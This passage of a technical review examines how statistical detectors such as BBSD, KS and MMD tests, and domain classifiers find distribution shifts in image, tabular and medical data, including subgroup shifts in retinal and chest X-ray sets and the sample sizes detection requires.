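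When the researchers grouped shifts by severity, BBSD averaged 0.54 on small shifts, 0.76 on medium ones and 1.00 on large ones at n = 10,000. But knock-out and adversarial shifts have no severity setting, and the researchers counted knock-out as small, adversarial changes as medium, and the mixture of medium image changes and knock-out as large. That mixture always alters half of the images, whereas the medium image change on its own sometimes alters only a tenth, so some of the difference between them may come from δ.

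### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu and colleagues repeated the protocol in 2026 with three of the original detectors: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on sparse random projections, and MMD. Across sample sizes, the mean absolute difference from the published averages was 0.030 to 0.053, depending on the detector. For raw-pixel KS at n = 10,000 and MMD at n = 1,000, the difference was 0.007.

The random projections matched less well, with rates about 0.14 below the original at both n = 10 and n = 1,000. Pullu and colleagues attribute the gap at n = 10 to the few values that a KS statistic can take with ten samples, but have no full explanation for the gap at n = 1,000. They did not rerun BBSD, so the reproduction supports the protocol and the baselines but doesn't test the original paper's main finding. It also compares averages over all shifts, which can agree even if the rates for individual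 shifts differ.

Their results differ greatly between datasets. At n = 1,000, all three detectors detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. MMD detected class knock-out in 60% of runs on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the KS detectors detected it in at most 27% and 13%. Adversarial shifts were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, the KS detectors detected none, and MMD detected 7%, or one run in 15.

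The original tables in the paper by Rabanser and colleagues pool MNIST and CIFAR-10, which a conference reviewer found "a bit odd". The reproduction supports that objection. Its rates on combined shifts were 1.00 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, and a pooled rate of 0.80 would hide that difference.

Pullu and colleagues also tracked the median p-value as the sample grew. The table shows the smallest n at which it fell below 0.05, pooled over datasets and severities. They ran MMD only up to n = 1,000.

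| Shift | Test | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | KS on raw pixels | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Gaussian noise | MMD | not reached | not reached | 1,000 |
| Rotation, translation and zoom | KS on raw pixels | not reached | 500 | 200 |
| Rotation, translation and zoom | MMD | not reached | 500 | 200 |
| Class knock-out | KS on raw pixels | not reached | 10,000 | 10,000 |
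| Class knock-out | MMD | not reached | not reached | 500 |

At δ = 1, KS needed fewer images to detect noise than to detect rotation and the other image changes, while MMD needed five times as many for noise as for those changes. So which shifts are harder to detect depends on the detector. The medians don't show how much of the KS result on noise comes from MNIST's black background, where even weak noise is easy to detect.

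The reproduction also tested two other detectors. The first, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects the data onto random directions and measures how far the values in one sample would have to move to match the other. With a fixed alarm threshold, it raised alarms in 50% to 100% of 60 no-shift control comparisons, depending on sample size, so its detection rates on the injected shifts are little evidence that it can detect them. The second, a fast approximation to MMD with a threshold from a permutation test, had false-alarm rates consistent with 5%.

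### Why the same shift is easy for one detector and hard for another

Detection of adversarial shifts depended heavily on the representation. BBSD detected them in 83% of runs at n = 1,000, pooled over MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even if it succeeded in every MNIST run, it must have detected the shift in at least 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 runs. KS tests on raw pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10.

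An adversarial attack moves a given pixel up by ε in some images and down by ε in others. Suppose the two directions are equally common and unrelated to the pixel's original brightness. If F is the cumulative distribution of that brightness and f is its density, the attack changes the cumulative distribution by

½F(z − ε) + ½F(z + ε) − F(z) ≈ ½ε² f′(z)

The attack's upward and downward changes to pixel values nearly cancel. For a bell-shaped brightness distribution with a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, an attack with ε = 8 produces a KS gap of about 0.002. At n = 1,000, a Bonferroni-corrected test on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image needs a gap of about 0.08 to detect a shift.

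The attack is also small compared with differences between photographs, which is a problem for MMD. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 moves an image a distance of about 440. Two unrelated photographs with the same standard deviation are typically about 4,700 apart.

But these thousands of tiny changes add up in the classifier's output, which BBSD tests, because each one pushes the classifier's loss in the same direction. BBSD also has an advantage in detecting knock-out on images, because an accurate classifier puts almost all the evidence about class 0 into one number, while in the image that evidence is spread over hundreds of pixels.

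A detector can completely miss a large change if it computes the wrong summary. The detector in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) converts each new value into its position u among the source values, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and then computes a score from u. The score u − ½ has an average of zero under no shift, and the average moves away from zero if values tend to rise or fall. But if the source is a normal distribution and the target differs only in its standard deviation σ, the average stays at exactly zero, however large σ is, because positive and negative scores cancel out.

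A different score, |2u − 1| − ½, measures distance from the middle. When the source standard deviation is 1, its average in the target is

(2/π) arctan(σ) − ½

This is zero at σ = 1 and about 0.20 at σ = 2, so the second score detects the change that the first cannot. Kuang and Xia recommend running detectors with both scores in parallel and averaging their evidence, which reduces power only slightly and keeps the false-alarm guarantee.

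Tests on many variables show the same pattern. *ASK-NN* (2026), a paper on a nearest-neighbour test, compares detectors on high-dimensional normal distributions. MMD and Hotelling's T² test, a classical test for a difference in means, had the highest detection rates when only the mean changed, while the paper's own test had the highest rate when only the variance changed. Gaussian noise on unclipped pixels raises the variance without changing the mean, so a noise benchmark favours detectors sensitive to variance.

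The classifier's architecture can also affect how quickly a shift is detected. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores of classifiers that flag harmful text. After the incoming prompts switched to paraphrases, the detector took 28 to 35 steps to raise an alarm with encoder models, which are built to represent text, and 70 to 86 steps with decoder models, which are built to generate it. Leong set each alarm threshold using only 50 unshifted streams and did not check how much of the difference came from noise in those thresholds.

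### Standard corruptions and larger images

CIFAR-10-C has more kinds of corruption than the original protocol, and again some are harder to detect than others. *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (2026) compares clean and corrupted images in pixel space. With 100 images of each, a domain classifier detected severe snow more reliably than JPEG compression or defocus blur. Snow adds bright streaks that are rare in clean photographs, while compression and blur mostly remove fine detail, a change that may be harder to learn from so few images.

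Detection also gets easier, on average, as corruptions become more severe. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well a classifier's uncertainty about a single image separates clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones. Averaged over 19 corruptions, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 56.4 at severity 1 to 75.0 at severity 5 for an ordinary classifier, and from 58.8 to 79.7 for the paper's own method. Random scores would give 50 if there were as many clean images as corrupted ones.

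These scores are for single images, so they cannot be compared with the detection rates of a test on a whole batch. A batch test can combine weak signals from hundreds of images into strong evidence. The ranking of the methods changed slightly with severity. R-EDL, one of the baselines, scored 1 point above the ordinary classifier at severity 1 and 1.4 points below it at severity 5. Both differences are within the reported variation, so the change in ranking may be due to chance.

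*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) tested detectors on ImageNet, with shifts ranging from simple noise to adversarial examples. KS tests on classifier outputs remained very effective with a strong classifier, but the paper's own detector did better overall across a wide range of sample sizes. It sets confidence thresholds on source data, computes a lower bound on the share of images that should pass each one, and raises an alarm when too few images in the current window pass. It also ran about five orders of magnitude faster than the best existing method, because it doesn't compare each window with the full source sample.

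Knock-out would be much harder to detect on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, because removing one class affects only 0.1% of the images. Correcting for 1,000 outputs instead of ten also raises the required KS gap by about a third. Even with 10,000 images on each side, the test needs a gap of about 0.033, more than 30 times the largest gap that removing one class can produce.

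### Scores on tabular data

BBSD did less well on tabular data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on 1,000 rows from each of 21 datasets. They compared source and target samples of 10 to 2,000 rows under 19 artificial shifts, grouped into ten types. The table shows detection rates for samples of 1,000 rows. Its last column gives the rates for BBSD combined with KS tests on each feature.

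| Shift | BBSD | KS on each column | Domain classifier | BBSD and KS on columns, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out of the majority class | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Only one minority class | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Small noise | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Medium noise | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial, ZOO attack | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial, boundary attack | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
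| Selection near the average row | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Selection against low values | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Under-sampling | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Over-sampling | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Small noise was the hardest shift for BBSD on images, but here it was among the easiest for all four detectors in the table. Columns of whole numbers may partly explain why, since even slight noise breaks up their repeated values. Some other detectors still did poorly on it, and the hard version of BBSD detected it at a rate of only 0.04. Knock-out remained difficult to detect. In the adult dataset, 76% of rows belong to the majority class, and removing a quarter of those rows lowers that share to 70%. Even with a perfect classifier, this produces a gap of only about 0.056, while BBSD needs about 0.066 to detect a shift with 1,000 rows on each side.

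The rates for the sample with only one class are surprisingly low, given that BBSD always detected the all-zeros image sample from n = 20. One likely reason is that too few rows were left to test. The shift starts from 2,000 held-out rows, and in eight of the 21 datasets the minority class makes up less than 6% of the data, which would leave fewer than 120 rows.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt counted detections differently from the image benchmarks. They averaged the p-values from five runs and counted a detection if the average was below the threshold. Four runs with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.30 would count as a miss because their average is 0.061, even though the detector raised an alarm in four of the five runs. A rate of 0.74 is therefore the share of datasets and settings with consistently low p-values.

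The overall accuracy scores also include a no-shift case for each dataset. If each dataset contributes ten types of shift and one no-shift case, a detector that never raises an alarm scores 1/11, or about 0.09. With ten rows, the basic detectors scored between 0.10 and 0.13, so they detected almost no shifts.

BBSD's detection rate depends on its classifier's accuracy. The researchers replaced a growing share of the random forest's predictions with random ones and measured the effect at 1,000 rows. When the classifier's average accuracy was 87%, BBSD detected small noise at a rate of 0.82. The rate fell to 0.42 when accuracy was 52%, and to zero at 40%. Random predictions don't depend on the input, so as their share grows, the classifier's output reflects less of the shift.

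Bonferroni correction also made BBSD too cautious. In a two-class problem, the two output probabilities add up to one, so the two KS tests are the same test and halving the threshold to 0.025 is unnecessary. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt instead compared random splits of the source data 100 times and used the 5% quantile of those p-values as the threshold. This threshold averaged 0.089 on the two-class datasets.

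The combined detector used this adjusted threshold and reached an accuracy of 0.83 with 2,000 rows, against 0.75 for KS tests on the columns and 0.63 for BBSD. The single detectors used the standard threshold. Adjusting the threshold also improved their rankings, so the benefit of combining them is smaller than these differences in accuracy.

### How the choice of shifts picks the winner

BBSD came first on images, but on tables it averaged 0.48 over ten types of shift, behind KS tests on columns (0.67) and the domain classifier (0.64). The studies used different data and classifiers, but also a different mix of shifts. Four of the ten types in the tabular study select or resample rows according to their features, and BBSD was weak on all four. On the two types that change the class proportions, BBSD led with 0.42, against 0.33 for the KS tests and 0.23 for the domain classifier.

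The top detector on the image benchmark can also depend on which shifts and sample sizes are included. At n = 1,000, BBSD averages 0.70 over the ten shifts and the untrained autoencoder with MMD averages 0.61. On the three noise levels alone, the autoencoder leads by 0.46 to 0.40, but that is 41 alarms against 36 in 90 runs each, a difference too small to rank them. At n = 10, the autoencoder has 17 alarms and BBSD has 5, almost all of them on large noise. The autoencoder would therefore rank above BBSD on a benchmark limited to noise and small samples.

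The severity of a shift matters as much as its type. BBSD has a perfect score on five of the ten image shifts at n = 10,000, so those shifts can't be used to tell whether another detector is better. Both detectors flag small noise at close to the false-alarm rate, so it doesn't separate them either. Replacing the noise levels of 1, 10 and 100 with several between 10 and 100 would give the benchmark more shifts on which detectors differ.

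At small sample sizes, one extreme shift can account for much of a detector's average score. BBSD averages 0.19 over the ten shifts at n = 10, and about 40% of its total score comes from the target containing only zeros, where nine of the ten classes are missing. Small noise, medium noise, small image changes and knock-out contribute nothing.

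## How well do detectors find a change in the mix of subpopulations?

Noise and blur produce target images that would almost never come from the source. With reweighting, every target image could have come from the source, so a detector can find the shift only from the changed proportions.

Suppose group g makes up a share π of the source and a share v of the target, and nothing else changes. If r(x) is the distribution of everyone outside the group, then

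q(x) − p(x) = (v − π)[p(x | g) − r(x)]

For any single variable, the true KS gap is the change in the group's share multiplied by the KS gap between the group and everyone else. A shift can therefore be hard to detect because the share barely changes or because the group resembles everyone else.

### Why checking one image at a time fails

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) tested whether ODIN, a widely used outlier detector, could detect a reweighted sample. ODIN slightly alters each image to raise a classifier's confidence, then treats low confidence as a sign that the image doesn't belong to the source. They set the threshold to accept 95% of source images.

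When the source contained no fives and the target contained only fives, ODIN rejected 80% of the target images. It rejected only 4% of the same target once the source included fives, slightly below the 5% of ordinary source images that it rejects anyway. Yet going from ten digits to one is a large shift, and BBSD easily detected a similar target of only zeros because it tests the whole batch.

Single-image checks do work when the new group is missing from the source data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) used a detector built on adult chest X-rays to find children's. It flagged 85.4% of the children's images and accepted 85.1% of the adults'.

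Even here, a small share of children's X-rays is hard to detect in a single day's batch. At those rates, a daily batch of 100 adult X-rays produces about 15 false flags, and replacing three to five of them with children's X-rays adds only two to four more flags. Chance alone moves the daily count by about that much. The researchers' CUSUM chart, which adds up small excesses from day to day, detected the change quickly but also raised some false flags before the children's images arrived.

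### Occluded digits and retinal images

In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) created a hidden group in MNIST by drawing a rectangle over part of the digit in a random half of the images. The target data contained only these occluded digits. A classifier trained on the mixed data recognised 98.6% of intact digits and 91.9% of occluded ones, so the shift would lower its accuracy.

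They compared three detectors. The first was a domain classifier. Its test statistic was the difference between the classifier's average outputs on held-out source and target images, and a permutation test gave the p-value.

The second was MMD with a learned kernel. A network f turns each image into 128 numbers, and the kernel combines two Gaussian similarities, g_a on those numbers and g_b on the raw pixels:

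k(x, y) = [(1 − λ) g_a(f(x), f(y)) + λ] g_b(x, y)

The constant λ keeps some weight on the pixels alone. The researchers trained the network to maximize the MMD between source and target training images, then ran the test on fresh images. The third detector was soft BBSD, which applies KS tests to the digit classifier's outputs.

With 100 or more test images, the domain classifier and the learned kernel both detected the occluded digits reliably, and the domain classifier was clearly better overall. The KS tests still had low power with 500 images, where ten corrected tests need a gap of about 0.11 to detect a shift. The share of occluded digits had risen by 50 percentage points, so the outputs for occluded and intact digits would have to differ by about 0.22 on at least one class. The outputs of a classifier that still recognises 92% of the occluded digits may well differ by less. False-alarm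 rates were close to 5%, except for the KS tests, whose rates were well below that. The researchers attributed this to the Bonferroni correction.

The detectors ranked in the same order on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from five hospitals. The source data included images from all five hospitals, and the target data came from only one. The domain classifier detected these changes very reliably and the learned kernel did well with about 50 images or more, while the KS tests' results varied widely from one hospital to another. Hospitals prepare and stain tissue differently, so each hospital's images differ a lot from the rest.

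The 2024 study by Koch and colleagues applied the three tests to 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients. The records include each patient's sex, ethnicity and co-existing conditions, such as cataract or glaucoma, and a rating of each image's quality. In every main experiment, the target contained only one group. These shifts are artificial because the researchers chose the mix, although the groups themselves are real.

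The table gives detection rates for the domain classifier. The rows with 1,000 training images each from source and target come from the 2024 study. The rows with the full training set come from the 2023 paper, which used nearly the same retinal data.

| Target contains only | Share in source | Training images | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with co-existing conditions | 10% | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
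| | | Full set | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One ethnic group (average) | 5% to 70% | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| | | Full set | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 40% | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | | Full set | 0.16 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 60% | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| | | Full set | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

All three tests raised false alarms about 5% of the time, and with 1,000 training images the domain classifier flagged the change in sex no more often than that. It needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 0.79 at n = 500. The change was large, with the share of women rising by 40 percentage points, but human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal image. The differences between the sexes seem to lie in fine detail. When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 96 pixels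 across, the detection rate for this change at n = 500 with the full training set fell from 1.00 to 0.66, while most other shifts were nearly as easy to detect as before.

The results for ethnicity show the effect of the other factor, the change in share. A target of only Latin American patients raises their share by 30 points, from 70% in the source to 100%, while a target of only Asian patients raises theirs by 95 points, from 5%. At n = 500, the domain classifier reached a perfect detection rate for White, African and Asian targets with 500 training images or fewer, but it needed 2,000 to come close for Latin American targets. If the 0.93 in the table averages these four groups equally, the classifier's rate for Latin American targets was about 0.72 with 1,000 training images.

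The other two tests mostly did worse. At n = 500 with 1,000 training images, the learned kernel scored 1.00 on co-existing conditions, 0.42 on image quality and 0.18 on sex. Its published score on ethnicity is also 1.00, which seems to conflict with the paper's statement that this test could not detect the Latin American shift. The KS tests on the disease classifier's outputs detected co-existing conditions perfectly with 100 images, probably because these conditions change the predicted disease grade. They were weaker on most of the other shifts.

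The choice of network also mattered. For the shift in image quality, replacing the 50-layer domain classifier with an 18-layer one hardly changed the detection rate at n = 500 (from 1.00 to 0.99), but using a network with only four convolutional layers reduced it to 0.18.

For comparison, the researchers also tested a target of images too poor to interpret, which the source did not contain. On this target, the domain classifier needed only about 100 training images and 50 test images from both the source and the target for perfect detection. The KS tests also needed only about 50 test images.

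These sample sizes understate what a clinic would need. The n in the table leaves out the training images, so detecting the change in sex at a rate of 0.79 takes 30,500 images from the new clinic, all collected after the shift. The shifts are also the largest possible, because one group replaces the whole mix. If the share of women rose from 60% to 70% instead of 100%, the gap on any score would be a quarter as large, and a test on that score would need roughly 16 times as many images.

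The researchers also tried weaker shifts in quality by over-sampling the low-quality images by a factor of 5, 10 or 100. The 2023 paper reports that the domain classifier detected the shift reliably even at a factor of 5. But if these are the 40% of images rated "adequate", a factor of 5 already raises their share to 77%.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Canada. They raised the share of one patient group by between 5% and 50% and ran an MMD test on a combination of autoencoder codes and classifier outputs. With 4,000 images in each sample, the result was significant after a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it took a 30% increase for patients over 65 and a 40% increase for male patients. With 500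 images, the p-value for male patients never fell below 0.1, and a small provider might take months to produce 4,000 X-rays.

Kore and colleagues first suspected that the test was more sensitive to younger patients than to older ones because younger patients are rarer (6% of the population, against 62%). But it was also more sensitive to inpatients (57% of the population) than to outpatients (19%), which the researchers could not firmly explain. A group's rarity doesn't determine how different its images look, so inpatients' images may differ more from everyone else's, which the formula above suggests would make them easier to detect. One possible reason for the difference is that staff often X-ray inpatients in bed with a portable machine.

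### When a new mix should not raise an alarm

Some changes in the proportions of subpopulations are routine. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a wildlife camera, with training pictures from both day and night. A batch from one night contains no daytime pictures, so an ordinary two-sample test raises an alarm every night. The operator could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss changes that matter, such as owls appearing in daytime pictures.

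Their solution is to give each sample s a context c, such as the time of day or the probability of belonging to a group. The null hypothesis is no longer p(s) = q(s) but

p(s | c) = q(s | c) for every context c that occurs in the target

The test statistic is the squared MMD between p(s | c) and q(s | c), averaged over target contexts. To estimate it, the detector sets aside 25% of the target contexts. For each one, it computes a weighted MMD that counts only source and target samples with similar contexts, and it averages the results.

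An ordinary permutation test would give the wrong p-value, because shuffling the source and target labels at random would also mix up the contexts. The detector instead estimates e(c), the probability that a sample with context c belongs to the target, and assigns each sample to the target with that probability. A night-time picture is therefore still likely to be assigned to the target in every reshuffle. The method works only if the source contains every context that occurs in the target.

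To measure false alarms, Cobb and Van Looveren ran each detector 100 times on data in which only the contexts had changed. A valid test then produces p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they measured the largest gap between the observed and the even distribution. For a valid test, this gap falls between 0.046 and 0.146 in 95% of cases. In a simple example with one variable, they halved the standard deviation of the contexts. The ordinary MMD test had a gap of 0.96, meaning it raised an alarm nearly every time. The context-aware test had a gap of 0.09.

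The two-Gaussian example applies the method to subpopulations. The source is a mixture of two clouds of points in the plane, whose positions, widths and proportions are redrawn in each run, so the clouds sometimes overlap heavily. The target mixes the clouds in new proportions, which should not raise an alarm. In half of the runs used to measure power, one cloud also moves by ε standard deviations or changes in width by a factor of ω, and the detector should flag that change.

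The detector isn't given labels for which cloud each point came from, so it fits a two-component mixture model to 25% of the source data and uses each point's estimated probability of belonging to the first cloud as that point's context. The baseline follows what a practitioner might do by hand: it picks a subsample of the source whose contexts match the target's and compares that subsample with the target using an ordinary MMD test.

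Power here is the chance that a run with a real change gets a lower p-value than a run in which only the proportions changed. A detector no better than chance scores 0.5, so these figures are not comparable with detection rates.

| Sample size | Calibration gap: context-aware | Baseline | Power, one cloud moves (ε = 0.6): context-aware | Baseline | Power, one cloud halves in width (ω = 0.5): context-aware | Baseline |
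|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 512 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 2,048 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The context-aware test stayed within the range expected from chance at these sizes, but the baseline did not, and more data did not improve it. The baseline's subsample never quite matches the target's contexts, and a larger sample makes the remaining mismatch easier to detect. With a gap of 0.38, its false-alarm rate at the 5% level could be as high as 43%. Small changes were still hard to detect with either test. When one cloud moved by 0.2 standard deviations, the context-aware test scored 0.53 with 128 samples and 0.78 with 2,048.

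Conditioning on context can also increase power. In a test on ImageNet photographs, Cobb and Van Looveren used six superclasses from the BREEDS hierarchy and took the model's predictions as context. They swapped the subclasses within one superclass and left the other five unchanged. With 1,024 images, the context-aware test scored 0.95 and the ordinary MMD test 0.65. The ordinary test compares every image with every other, so the large differences between superclasses add noise that makes a change within one of them harder to detect. Once three or more superclasses had changed, the two tests did about equally well at this sample size.

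Developers who choose a context are deciding which changes are safe to ignore, and they can choose badly. Suppose the developers of the retinal classifier made ethnicity the context. If a clinic then served only the ethnic group in which the classifier catches half of the cases, the detector would raise no alarm, even though its users would want one.

### Separating a change in prevalence from a change in the images

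The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Recalibrating the classifier's outputs may be enough if a disease has become more common, but it can make predictions worse if the hospital has bought a new scanner. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these two causes apart without labels. They resampled chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images to change the share of sick patients, of women, or of images from a particular scanner or site, and ran each setting 200 times.

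They compared KS tests on a classifier's outputs with MMD on image features, which are the numbers a network computes from an image before making a prediction. The features came from several networks, including self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. The next table combines their results with one from Badea and colleagues, who altered the images rather than the mix of subpopulations and used a form of MMD on both outputs and features.

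| Change | Sample size | Classifier outputs | Image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sick patients | 1,000 images | Best of the single detectors | Under 50% on average |
| Share of women, chest X-rays | 1,000 images | Under 5% | 100% (self-supervised) |
| Share of each scanner, mammograms | 250 exams | 25% | At least 80%, except with an untrained network |
| Altered images, chest X-rays | 200 images | 52% | 97% |

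Classifier outputs work best for detecting a change in the share of sick patients, for the same reason that BBSD did well on class knock-out in images. But training also makes the classifier discard information that doesn't help its task, which often includes the patient's sex and the make of the scanner. General image features keep that information.

Detectors were most sensitive when they used self-supervised features, detecting 85% of the changes in the proportions of men and women with only 250 chest X-rays. Detectors that used features from the disease classifier or from a network trained to label everyday photographs missed a drop in the share of women from 44% to 25% in one dataset, even with large samples. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better, so a hospital may not need to train its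 own.

The choice of features may also partly explain why Kore and colleagues, who tested autoencoder codes and classifier outputs, needed 4,000 chest X-rays and a much larger change in the sex ratio. The two studies used different patients, so this comparison is rough. The retinal results are even less comparable, because sex is much easier to see in a chest X-ray than in a retina. Roschewitz and colleagues also left out domain classifiers, because a new one must be trained for each target sample. Their results therefore don't show whether self-supervised features would beat the best detector in the retinal studies.

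Because the kind of shift is not known in advance, they combined the two approaches in a detector called "Duo". It runs the KS test for each of the C classes and one MMD test on self-supervised features, with a Bonferroni correction for C + 1 tests. With 1,000 images, it detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time. False-alarm rates were around 5%, except on the mammograms, where the tests on outputs produced somewhat too many false alarms. The researchers attribute this to the uneven class sizes. Another possible cause is that each exam contributes four images, which the KS test treats as independent.

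To identify the type of shift, the method first estimates the class proportions in the target. It gives each class j a weight w_j = q(j)/p(j). If the images within each class haven't changed, then q(x)/p(x) = Σ_j w_j p(j | x), and it follows that

p(i) = average over target images of p(i | x) / Σ_j w_j p(j | x)

The method looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying this equation for every class, with the classifier's outputs in place of p(j | x). It then resamples the source to match the estimated proportions and repeats the tests:

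- If the image features no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence.
- If they still differ, the images have changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it, prevalence has changed as well, and the method reports a mixed shift.
- Otherwise it reports a change in the images only.

With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner and site shifts. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and even with 1,000 images it identified 85% of them overall and only 75% of those that combined sex and prevalence shifts in PadChest, one of the two chest X-ray datasets. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both change the image features.

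The first rule treats the lack of a significant difference as proof that there is none. With a small sample, the method can miss a subtle change in the images and report a mixed shift as a pure prevalence shift. The method can also err when a new scanner changes the classifier's outputs. Suppose the scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier, so the classifier predicts more pneumonia. The equation for the weights then no longer holds, and the method will overestimate the number of sick patients. Resampling the source to match that estimate could make the outputs agree again, and the method would report a mixed shift although prevalence never changed. The mammography experiments were unlikely to reveal this error, since changes of scanner mostly left the outputs alone.

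Dolin and colleagues likewise caution that prevalence estimates from unlabelled data depend on assumptions. The estimate could be checked directly against expert labels for a small sample of the new patients. Dolin and colleagues suggest stratifying that sample by clinical and demographic group so that fewer labels are needed.

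## Are artificial shifts easier to detect than natural ones, and why?

Many artificial shifts are easier to detect than natural ones, mostly because researchers make them large. Benchmark scores on these easier shifts overstate how well a detector will work in a clinic. But the smallest artificial shifts are harder to detect than many natural ones. A statistical test compares two sets of numbers, so its result depends only on how they differ, not on whether the shift is artificial or natural.

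The claim therefore needs a reason why artificial shifts would produce larger differences, or differences that suit the usual tests better. Four are plausible:

- researchers choose high severities;
- the same alteration moves every sample in the same direction;
- altered samples fall outside the range of real data, or carry traces in low-level statistics such as brightness and fine texture;
- benchmark samples are independent draws, while real data often arrive in clusters, such as several scans of one patient.

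To judge these reasons, it helps to know how the size of a shift determines the number of samples a detector needs.

### From the size of a shift to the sample size

The total variation distance T between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a researcher edits a fraction δ of the target, and r is the distribution of edited samples, T scales with δ just as the KS gap and the MMD do:

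T(p, q) = δ T(p, r)

Chance differences between samples shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so the number of samples a KS or MMD test needs to detect a difference of size δ grows roughly as 1/δ². Detecting a difference ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many samples.

The 2026 reproduction by Pullu and colleagues fits this rule. Their KS test on raw pixels needed 50 images to detect noise at δ = 1, so the rule predicts 200 at δ = 0.5 and 5,000 at δ = 0.1. The smallest samples in which the test detected the noise were 200 and 10,000 images, and the protocol included no sizes between 1,000 and 10,000.

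The rule overestimates the required n if the edited images could never have come from the source and the detector can recognise them, because one such image is then enough to detect the shift. The required n grows only as 1/δ in this case. With δ = 0.1, a sample of 16 images has an 81% chance of containing at least one edited image, and with δ = 0.01 it takes about 160 images to reach 80%.

Total variation also sets a ceiling for every detector. It is possible to pair source and target images so that the two images in a pair are identical with probability 1 − T. Two samples of n images then coincide completely with probability (1 − T)ⁿ, and no detector can distinguish samples that coincide. For a test with false-alarm rate α, this gives

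detection rate ≤ α + 1 − (1 − T)ⁿ

A representation can reduce T but never increase it, so the ceiling holds whatever the detector computes from the images.

### Removing a class is always a small shift

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a classifier that never makes a mistake. If class 0 loses a share T of the total probability, each of the other nine gains T/9. The power of a chi-squared test depends on

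λ = n Σ (q_c − p_c)²/p_c = n × (100/9) T²

where p_c and q_c are the source and target shares of class c. With nine degrees of freedom and a 5% level, 80% power requires λ ≈ 15.65, so n ≈ 1.41/T² if the source sample is very large. The table compares this test with a one-sided test that looks only at class 0, which is possible only if the analyst already knows which class to watch.

| Share of class 0 removed | T | n for chi-squared test | n for test on class 0 only | Ceiling on detection rate at n = 10 |
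|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100 | 140 | 29 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.047 | 630 | 210 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 17,000 | 6,500 | 0.14 |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated for an unlimited source sample. With m source images, nm/(n + m) replaces n in the formula for λ, and this is always less than m. Rabanser and colleagues used 10,000 validation images as their source sample, so even with perfect labels, no number of target images would have given the chi-squared test 80% power to detect the removal of a tenth of a class.

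The same ceiling explains why a change of hospital can be much easier to detect. Ginsberg and colleagues' detector raised an alarm on 97% of ten-image samples of lymph-node tissue from a new hospital. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that is possible only if T is at least 0.22, more than twice the value for removing an entire class, and the true T is probably well above this minimum. The natural shift was easier to detect because it was larger.

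### Weak noise is small only in some representations

T has no such limit when noise is added to every image, but the noise can still barely change the numbers that a detector tests. For example, if a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 across images, adding noise with standard deviation σ raises the pixel's standard deviation to √(60² + σ²).

Noise is easier to detect in the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Neighbours in a photograph are usually similar, but noise affects each of them separately. If their brightness has a correlation of 0.95, the difference has a standard deviation of only 19, so the same noise is much larger relative to it.

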